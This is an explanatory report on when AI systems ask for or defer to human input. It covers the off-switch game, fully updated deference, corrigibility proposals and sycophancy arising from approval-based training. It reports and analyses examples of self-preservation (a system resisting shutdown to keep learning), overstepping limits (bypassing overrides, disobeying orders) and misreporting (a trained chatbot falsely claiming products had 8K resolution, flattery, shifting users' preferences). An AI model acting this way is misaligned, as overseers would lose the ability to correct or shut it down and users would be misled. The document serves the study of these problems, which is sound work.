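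Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across an office building. It knows one slow route that bothers nobody. Rolling over a carpet would save six minutes, propping open a fire door would save four, and moving some boxes would save one. The robot won't do any of these without permission, and it can ask about only one.

| Question | Largest regret if the answer is yes | Largest regret if the answer is no |
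|---|---|---|
| May I cross the carpet? | 0 minutes | 4 minutes |
| May I prop open the fire door? | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| May I move the boxes? | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

If the robot asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it takes the slow route. At worst, people would have allowed it to use the fire door, so it loses at most four minutes. With either of the other questions, it could lose six, so it asks about the carpet. If it could ask two questions, it would ask about the carpet and the fire door and lose at most one minute.

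This rule protects people from a system's undeserved confidence, because the system needs their permission however confident it is. It can also avoid the problem with forbidding all side effects. In the recommender example, the system could improve nothing while every omitted attribute had to stay the same. Under this rule, each permission makes a new option available.

However, the rule ignores probabilities even when they are reliable. Suppose people would allow wheels on the carpet 1% of the time and an open fire door 90% of the time. The robot would still ask about the carpet, even though that question would save an average of only 0.06 minutes and the question about the door would save 3.6.

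### Asking before an irreversible step

So far, a poor choice of question has mostly wasted time. But some mistakes can't be undone, so a system can't safely learn to avoid them by trial and error. Suppose an agent faces two unfamiliar buttons, one of which leads to a permanently good outcome and the other to a permanently bad one. It can't work out which to press by calculation alone. It needs outside information, which it can get by asking.

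*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often such an agent must ask. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent aims to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. Even a 99.9% chance of safety at each step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so the total risk has to be small, not just the average risk per step.

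The agent must be able to apply an answer to situations similar to the one it asked about. The researchers assume that using the mentor's action from one situation in another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. In their follow-up paper, described below, they give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

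Theorem 4.1 shows that, despite this assumption, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps as T grows is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that guessed throughout would be wrong about 500,000 times and have about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

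An agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give the agent a set of possible patterns, which it weights by how well they have matched the mentor's past answers. At each step, it picks a pattern according to these weights and looks for a sufficiently similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action that pattern gives. If it finds one, it takes that action, and otherwise it asks. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

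As the number of steps T grows, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T. Both the gap and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore approach zero.

An agent could avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also perform well, in environments where some steps can't be undone. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier measures cover only what an agent does after a mistake, so an agent that has pressed the wrong button gets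 a perfect score if every later action is equally bad.

Theorem 10 shows that the agent's total shortfall grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × log T, so its average shortfall per step approaches zero. The number of questions grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows the resulting limits on how often the agent may ask, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
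|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might need less help, especially if it began with some training data. Still, if each situation takes hundreds of numbers to describe, the agent would have to ask at nearly every step for any realistic length of time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also note that the agent must measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

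Both papers count it as a success when the agent needs its mentor less and less, which makes sense because the mentor in the model always behaves the same way. But real people change their minds, and an agent that has learned to copy last year's mentor will find this year's situations just as familiar, so it has little reason to check whether the mentor would still give the same answers.

### Features outside the system's vocabulary

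All the methods for choosing questions depend on how the system describes the world. Mindermann and colleagues build their questions from features specified in advance, and Merker and colleagues assume the robot has a list of candidate features. The neural networks that Zhou and Biyik use don't need such a list, but they still receive only certain information, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's parts. If people care about something this information leaves out, the system will have difficulty recognising that it should ask about it.

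Suppose Alice uses a wheelchair, and her assistant describes flights only by price, stops and overnight travel. Two flights are the same on all three, but one lands at an airport without step-free access. Asking Alice to choose between them would be a good way to discover that the assistant's descriptions leave out accessibility. However, every objective the assistant can represent gives the two flights the same score, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 50% chance of either answer whichever objective is correct. The information gain is therefore zero, and the assistant will never choose to ask the question.

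The omission can also distort what the assistant learns from other questions. If flights to the more accessible airports tend to cost more, Alice will often choose the more expensive option. The assistant may conclude that she doesn't mind high prices and become confident enough to stop asking about them. It will then buy her an expensive flight to an airport she can't use.

Plaut and colleagues propose that an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. This gives some protection because the agent doesn't have to know which feature is causing the problem, but its measure of similarity has to capture how the new situation differs from familiar ones. If a car's description of the road leaves out ice, an icy road will look like the dry road it drove on yesterday, and the car won't ask for help.

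A system can sometimes notice that its vocabulary is too small. Merker and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot checks how well its features explain a person's behaviour and flags what they can't account for. If Alice kept rejecting flights that the assistant expected her to like, it could take this as a sign that a feature was missing. This works only after she has seen flights that differ in accessibility and her choices have become too surprising to pass for ordinary mistakes. The assistant could also ask her whether anything else matters. It wouldn't do so under any of the rules described here, because they require it to value a question by working out in advance what each possible answer would imply, and it can't anticipate the answer "step-free access".

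## Why might a system stop asking or listening?

An assistant that never asks Alice about step-free access might still cancel the flight when she objects, depending on how much weight it gives her objection against its own estimate of what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. In the model, a system that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person stop it, but it can lose that reason as it learns.

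### The off-switch game

As in the previous section, U is the value of an action to a person, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The person knows U but can't write it down for the robot. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is a form of deference, which means letting a person decide whether an action goes ahead.

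The robot's objective is the person's own utility, so it places no value on staying switched on for its own sake. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth as much as a free and truthful answer. Theorem 1 gives its advantage, Δ, over the better of the other two options:

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The first quantity is the robot's expected loss from switching itself off when the action is good, and the second is its expected loss from acting when the action is bad. The file-deleting assistant scores +10 if the owner welcomes the deletion and −100 if not. With a 1% chance of harm, the two quantities are 9.9 and 1, so waiting is worth 1 more than acting.

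The advantage of waiting is positive whenever the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is highly confident about which. It comes from treating the person's decision as evidence about U, not from a rule that tells the robot to obey. If the person's use of the off switch were unrelated to U, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

As the robot becomes certain that the action is good, the advantage of waiting for the person's decision shrinks to zero. At full certainty, waiting and acting are equally good if the person is perfectly rational, but any chance that the person will wrongly refuse makes acting strictly better.

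### When people make mistakes

The original analysis assumed particular forms for the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derived the value of waiting under any beliefs and error rates. Suppose the owner of the files gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. At a 1% chance of harm, deleting at once is worth 8.90 and waiting is worth 9.36, so the assistant should wait. At a 0.1% chance, deleting at once is worth 9.89 and waiting is worth 9.49. Waiting is worth less in this case mainly because the owner mistakenly refuses some harmless deletions.

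The table shows when waiting is the best of the three options in this example.

| How often the person answers wrongly | Chances of harm at which waiting is best |
|---|---|
| Never | Anything between 0% and 100% |
| 1% | 0.10% to 91% |
| 5% | 0.52% to 66% |
| 20% | 2.4% to 29% |
| 50% | None |

The system acts on its estimate of the person's error rate, which may differ from the true rate. If the owner is wrong 5% of the time but the assistant's estimate is 20%, then at a 1% chance of harm it will delete the files without waiting. A system can therefore stop listening because it overrates its own knowledge or underrates the person's.

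Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows an action follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. If the robot's beliefs about U are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override)

where the slope is how quickly the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and an override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting, and so does a person whose decisions track the value of the action closely. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero. The second term does not, because a fallible person will still sometimes override a correct guess. Learning thus eventually gives the robot a reason to bypass the person.

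A system should sometimes stop asking or listening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, since the car knows fairly well what it should do and the child is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong. A system that wrongly considers an adult a poor judge applies the same reasoning.

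As its creators acknowledge, the model is also limited because the robot's only source of information is the person's decision about the off switch. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

### The argument from fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, bases an objection on that possibility. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other subjects, sets out the objection in detail, using six premises.

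1. The system's objective is to achieve what people really want, and it is unsure which of several objectives that is.
2. No single outcome does well on all of them, so acting on a guess is costly.
3. What people do is evidence about which objective is correct.
4. The system can collect this evidence for as long as it stays switched on.
5. Once it has learned all it can, it will achieve more by its own estimate than people would without it.
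6. It can foresee this now.

Suppose the system begins to pursue one of three possible objectives, and its programmers reach for the off switch. The system infers that this objective is wrong and that the other two are equally likely to be right. Pursuing the right one would be worth 100 and the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 50 on average. Pursuing an even mixture of the two might also be worth 50. If people took over, they would pursue the right objective less efficiently and achieve 60. Given only these options, the system prefers to let the programmers switch it off.

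But it could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that one. If this is worth 95, it beats shutdown. The expected benefit of learning later gives the system a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has finished learning.

According to Arbital, blocking this by making the system believe that it can't learn any more from people would also remove its reason to defer to them. The system was willing to be switched off because it expected people to pursue the right objective, and if they do, it can learn that objective from their behaviour. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, since the system would act on the average of the objectives it considers possible, like the routing software that could never learn what residents wanted.

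None of this would be alarming if the system ended up with the right objective, but the argument further claims that every learning rule anyone can now write down would probably end far from what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a system that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to switch it off, pointing out that it is still unsure about the colour. It asks them for their favourite colour and, once they answer, has no further use for them.

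The answer to a preference query can therefore remove a system's last reason to listen. A less dramatic example would be delivery software that assumes residents care only about when vans arrive. It asks which hours they prefer, they choose the morning, and it sends every van then. When they complain that the street has become dangerous for children, the software has no reason to act on the complaint, because they have already answered the only question it treats as relevant.

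In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers a system that treats its goal as settled and gives no weight to the chance that an override might correct it. For most goals, people's power to override such a system lowers the goal's expected achievement. A correctly specified goal of human welfare would rule out destroying the people who hold that power, but would not by itself rule out managing them so that they never use it. The system could therefore make their preferences irrelevant without disabling their off switch. Clark acknowledges that how often AI systems hold goals in this way is contested, and that a system uncertain of its goal can instead have an incentive to preserve people's power to override it.

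### Is it harmful if the learning is right?

The main reply is that much of this reasoning is correct but doesn't describe a failure. If the system's possible objectives include the true one and it learns correctly, then staying on really is worth 95 to people and switching it off is worth 60, so someone who switched it off would be making a mistake by their own standards. If the system is wrong about these values, the fault lies in its initial beliefs rather than in how much it defers.

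Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, made a similar case in an exchange with Yudkowsky published on Astral Codex Ten. He objected that the paperclip system is certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its designers had given every better objective a probability of zero. He also argued that staying on to observe is an action, so a system playing the off-switch game would announce that it planned to stay on and let people decide, unless it was already certain of their decision or staying on was guaranteed to be harmless.

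The numerical example shows when this protection fails. The system considers two objectives equally likely, and under both, staying on is worth 95 and being switched off is worth 60. No answer could change its decision, so asking permission has no value. If it also expects people to make occasional mistakes, it will do better not to ask. Theorem 1 protects people when the system is unsure whether switching it off would be better for them. Uncertainty about what they want is not enough if staying on is better under every objective the system considers. Including one plausible objective under which its continued operation does harm would again give it a reason to wait.

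Russell added that the learned objective needn't be perfect. If pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. This follows because he assumes the error has little effect on the outcome. But a small error in the objective can have a large effect, as with the assistant that valued one unpleasant state wrongly and stayed in it forever.

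Yudkowsky replied that any rule people know how to state would lead the system to stop collecting evidence while its estimate was still far from human values. He argued that even a perfect rule would produce a system that nobody needed to correct, which is different from one that people can correct. If its programmers had left out a line of code, the system wouldn't let them add it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences that they can no longer correct.

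The result then depends on how the system infers preferences from behaviour. The blog's author gives the example of rewriting his article several times, frowning and swearing at the keyboard. Nobody would conclude that he likes writing and deleting articles, but a learning system needs a rule for separating what people want from what they do by mistake, out of habit or as a means to something else. If the rule is wrong, more observations will make the system more confident without correcting the error.

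*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there may be a limit to how much one correct action can correct a system that treats it only as efficient behaviour, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose one shopper wants oat milk and another would be equally happy with oat or two other kinds, so both might buy oat milk. If an assistant's owner is the first shopper but it begins with only a 20% belief that she is, seeing her buy oat milk raises this to just 43%, so the assistant still thinks she is more likely to be the second.

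### When the true preference is missing

The danger is greatest when the system's list of possible preferences leaves out the true one. Suppose the delivery software considers only two possibilities, that residents dislike vans at night or that they don't mind vans at all. In fact, they object to vans in the daytime, when children play in the street. The software asks before each daytime delivery and assumes that residents answer wrongly 5% of the time.

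Daytime vans are harmless under both possibilities, so an objection has a 5% probability under either. Even a thousand objections would therefore not help the software determine which is correct. Suppose the software had also given a one-in-a-million probability to residents disliking daytime vans. An objection is 19 times as likely under that possibility as under the others, so five objections in a row would make that possibility more likely than not.

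The problem gets worse if the software is also learning how reliable residents are. Suppose it starts with a 99% belief that they answer wrongly 5% of the time and a 1% belief that they answer at random, and again leaves out daytime noise and danger. Each objection is ten times as likely from people who answer at random as from people who answer wrongly 5% of the time, so each one makes the software give less weight to the next. After three objections, it is 91% sure that residents answer at random, and the table above shows that it does not defer to people who do.

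*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders and then does what its estimate recommends, even if the person has just ordered something else. If its model is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. The robot can only do better by disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best ones.

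An incorrect model of human preferences can make a system ignore some orders every time. Milli and colleagues prove that the robot they study will carry out an order only if that order is the best choice under at least one set of preferences the robot considers possible. For example, a heating system might be designed on the assumption that people want either as much warmth as possible or as little as possible. A medium setting is not the best choice under either preference, so the system would override every request for one.

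In simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary, but they still outperformed the obedient robot and eventually learned as much as robots with the correct features. It is therefore much safer to give a system too many features than too few.

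The method of inference also affects how readily the robot follows orders. One simple method picks the preferences that make the person's orders so far most probable, without assuming beforehand that some preferences are likelier than others. A robot using this method will follow the person's first order if any robot in this family would. It also takes the same actions whether it overestimates or underestimates how error-prone the person is, because that mistake scales all its estimated preferences together without changing their ranking. The method that is optimal when the robot's model is correct has neither property.

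*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about preferences may not protect against a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a system can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The system correctly gives each possibility a probability of 50%. But in 10% of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the system calculates the risky path's value as either 2 or 54.

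The faulty system is still uncertain about what the person wants, and its probabilities are still right. But both of its possible values are above 1, so it takes the risky path whatever the person tells it. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because being switched off is worth 0. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with the bad outcome, people lose 50. This alone takes 2.5 off the average, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the system isn't worth using on average, whatever people do.

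### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, but an assistant may have read code or documents that its user hasn't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares.

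Their main example also involves deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained some code to do the deletion, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
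| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. The best the user can do is refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This is worth 1 overall. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A request is then more useful because the assistant doesn't always make one. The user knows that the code is modern, so they can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0 for the full 5.

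Garber and colleagues show that a system can defer less to a user who is better informed. Their example is a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant gets its highest average payoff, 1, by asking every time. If the user can see the whole number, the highest average rises to 1.33, and the assistant gets it by running code A without asking and checking with the user only about code B. The user now knows enough to make good decisions about code B, but only if a question always means code B, so the assistant has to stop asking about code A.

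The user is better off on average but has lost the chance to refuse code A, and the arrangement works only if the assistant's payoffs and probabilities are right. Garber and colleagues also found such reversals when the user drew no conclusion from being asked, so signalling is not the only cause.

Letting the assistant and the user communicate gives equally mixed results. The assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the user everything it has observed, but it never needs to defer if the user can tell it everything. Both arrangements would be worth 2 in the first example, so the payoff gives no reason to leave the decision with the user. They would differ only if the assistant had misjudged what the outcomes were worth. Partial communication can even reduce deference, and in some games allowing the assistant one more possible message takes it from always deferring to almost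 never deferring.

These results assume that people are rational, that asking is free and that the game has a single round.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to set a floor on uncertainty. The designers of the file-deleting assistant could prevent it from estimating the chance of harm at below 1%, however much evidence it had. If its owner were wrong 5% of the time, the assistant would always wait. If the real chance of harm were 0.1%, the floor would reduce expected value by 0.40 per deletion. If it were 10%, the floor would increase expected value by about 9 per deletion.

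However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. In their simulations, extra uncertainty made the system more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. The floor on uncertainty must also apply to the right thing. Carey's faulty system was appropriately uncertain about the person's preferences, but it was certain that the risky path was better than being switched off.

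Designers could instead widen the range of preferences that a system considers, and the simulations with extra features support this approach. Carey objects that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, and any of these might contain the error that people later need to correct.

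A third proposal is to test the model before trusting it. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order for an initial period while it checks how often its own model would have led it to follow an order if that order had been the first. If the model fails too often, the robot stays obedient. In simulations with ten trial orders, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when they weren't. But the test relies on the robot perceiving the orders correctly. Carey describes a robot that perceives a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the person chooses the good one, the robot predicts every choice perfectly and passes the test, but it then performs the bad one forever.

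Arbital suggests looking for a system that could conclude, when people try to switch it off, that its own reasoning will go wrong even after accounting for their attempt. This is difficult because a system normally revises its beliefs in light of new evidence and then treats the revised beliefs as the best guide to action. Nobody had worked out how to make a system expect its best revised beliefs to be worse than people's judgement.

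Deference could also be a goal in itself or a fixed rule, so that it doesn't depend on what the system believes about people. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from a 2015 paper by Soares and others, and adds that a corrigible system will not work against its operators to prevent a shutdown. Carey tries several ways of building corrigibility into a system.

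- The programmers can hard-code the system to shut down on command. In Carey's example this makes the system worth using again, with an average value of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the command is available, it will.
- They can reward it for shutting down. If the reward is large enough to attract the faulty system, it attracts the working one too, and both shut down without doing anything useful.
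- They can pay it exactly what it would have earned by continuing, which is known as utility indifference. In the version Carey examines, the system then has no strong reason to avoid the off switch, but a trivial one is enough. If it could gain slightly by using the switch's hardware for something else, it would do so.

Carey also considers letting the person break the tie when a system is exactly indifferent. The system would then be indifferent whenever shutdown was possible, so the person would have to make every decision, leaving the system no autonomy.

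Clark mentions a different approach, Thornley's proposal to give a system incomplete preferences. For some pairs of outcomes, such a system would neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. Clark's argument that overrides are a drawback doesn't apply to this system, because the argument only works if the system can compare all outcomes on a single scale. The off-switch game also uses such a scale, so its guarantee of deference wouldn't apply either, and designers would need a separate argument that the system would behave well.

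Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, that can override the rest of the system even if they have made large errors elsewhere. The system would also need a small incentive to keep the module and none to damage or ignore it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but did not construct one. A working module would let people stop the delivery vans, but the software would still have no reason to ask the residents before sending them out.

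## What if people's answers are mistaken or shaped by the system?

Suppose the delivery software does send residents a short weekly survey about the vans, and plans its routes to get the best ratings. Most residents are at work during the day and don't notice daytime vans, so the software moves deliveries to the afternoon, when children are walking home from school. The ratings improve, but the street gets more dangerous. Although the residents give regular feedback, their concern for the children's safety has no effect on the deliveries.

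Telling the residents about the afternoon traffic wouldn't solve every problem with the survey. They might stop minding the noise after a year, and the software would then treat it as harmless. A family that has just moved in might not yet know what will bother them.

### Training on approval

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied what happens when a chatbot's advice is rated before anyone knows how it turned out. Their chatbots advised shoppers, who could pick one of three products or buy nothing. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, while the shopper had to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000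 when an $800 television would have met the requirement scored 0.8.

The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger language model playing the shopper and choosing the better of two conversations. When the larger model chose straight after the conversations, satisfaction with the chatbot rose throughout training, but the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so on average the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, yet in a marketplace test the model used more of all four kinds of misleading language the paper measures, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

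Human users may also give lower ratings to a more accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one language model by varying its instructions. The "objective" version was to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two sycophantic versions were to flatter users and agree with them, one mildly and the other strongly. The baseline had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain first ran all four versions through standard tests, including one in which a user repeatedly pushed for a different answer.

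| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then assigned 200 people to each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. Another 198 people each used one version to get feedback on two emails they had written. Participants found the objective version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

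A company that chose among these assistants by user ratings would therefore drop the most accurate one. However, accuracy was measured in the tests, not in the conversations that people rated. Questions about the working week have no answer key, so participants had little chance to notice which version was more reliable. The two sycophantic versions were also rated no higher than the baseline, so the study provides no evidence that making an ordinary chatbot more flattering would raise its ratings.

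*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models were already sycophantic before preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons of answers. Many researchers blame that stage for sycophancy. The paper measured the models after each stage of training, using three different tests of sycophancy. By the end of the earlier stage, in which a model usually imitates example answers, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

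For these models, then, approval was at most a secondary cause of sycophancy, and fixing only the preference training would leave most of it in place. But all three learned from published sets of comparisons, so the result doesn't show what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its own users' reactions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user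 feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift, but the exact contribution of the thumbs data remains unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' reactions. Approval was thus part of both what the model optimised and how the company checked the result, and a check that favours agreeable answers is unlikely to reveal that training has favoured them too.

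User feedback also helped to reverse the mistake. OpenAI monitored early use of the new version for two days, including what users said about it, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. People may press thumbs-up on each flattering answer and still dislike an assistant that always flatters them, so the kind of feedback a company collects matters as well as the amount.

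OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Reasons and hindsight

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that another obvious safeguard, asking raters to explain their choices, is a poor check, even though giving reasons might make them think harder. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified each choice. Four times per person, the page that asked for reasons showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer, which claimed that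 Lucifer was itself a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

The swaps show that people can fluently defend a judgement they never made. They don't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swaps came afterwards. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on comparisons with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of them reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so accuracy, the usual measure of quality, would hardly have revealed the damage. Wu suggests recording how confident raters are, checking their answers for consistency, or having them settle on criteria before they choose.

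Liang and colleagues propose giving raters better information. In their method, called hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the shopper does after the conversation and how the purchase turns out. The judge sees this outcome before comparing the conversations. The simulation can leave the chatbot's sales talk out of its input, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. With hindsight simulation, the true value of the purchases rose during training and ended above zero. The trained chatbot correctly told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The researchers also report that, in an online study, real users made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used chatbots trained this way.

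A buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effect of a chatbot's advice about a marriage may take years to appear, and a simulation of those years could easily be wrong. Asking people to judge in hindsight also relies on their later views, which the system may have changed. Someone who is content after a year with a flattering assistant may have received good advice, or may have come to want what the assistant supplies. OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction has the same weakness.

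### Which self should the system serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. At every step the person is in some "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. Each state has its own reward function, which assigns a value to every possible action at every step, including actions taken while the person is in another state. The system's actions can change the person's state. If no single way of behaving is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous". In that case, knowing exactly what the person would want in each state doesn't settle what the system should do.

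In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob, an ordinary user, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob values being shown a theory at −100, and the believing Bob values it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to both, and that the system runs for five steps.

| Whose judgement counts | Never showing theories | Always showing them | What the system does |
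|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Shows them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 5 × 100 = 500 | Shows them |
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | 5 × −100 = −500 | Does nothing |
| Bob as he was at the start, if he was already a believer | 0 | 5 × 100 = 500 | Shows them |

A recommender that learns from clicks roughly judges each step by the user's preferences at that moment. Bob's original dislike of the theories therefore counts only on the first step, while his later enthusiasm counts on all the others. To keep the system from converting him, he would have to rate the first theory below −400, or below −9,900 if the system planned over 100 steps. The further ahead the system plans, the less Bob's original preferences count. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them.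 If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Ordinary RLHF resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. In that case, the original Bob's preferences are irrelevant by this report's test, because the system would behave the same way whether his dislike was −100 or −1,000,000.

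Learning Bob's preferences once and then optimising them avoids this problem, but it preserves whatever he wanted at the time. If he began as a believer and later lost interest, the system would try to convert him back. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because a believer who answers the new questions honestly will ask for more of the same. This failure differs from the overoptimisation that fresh feedback can reduce, because Bob's latest answers accurately describe what he now wants.

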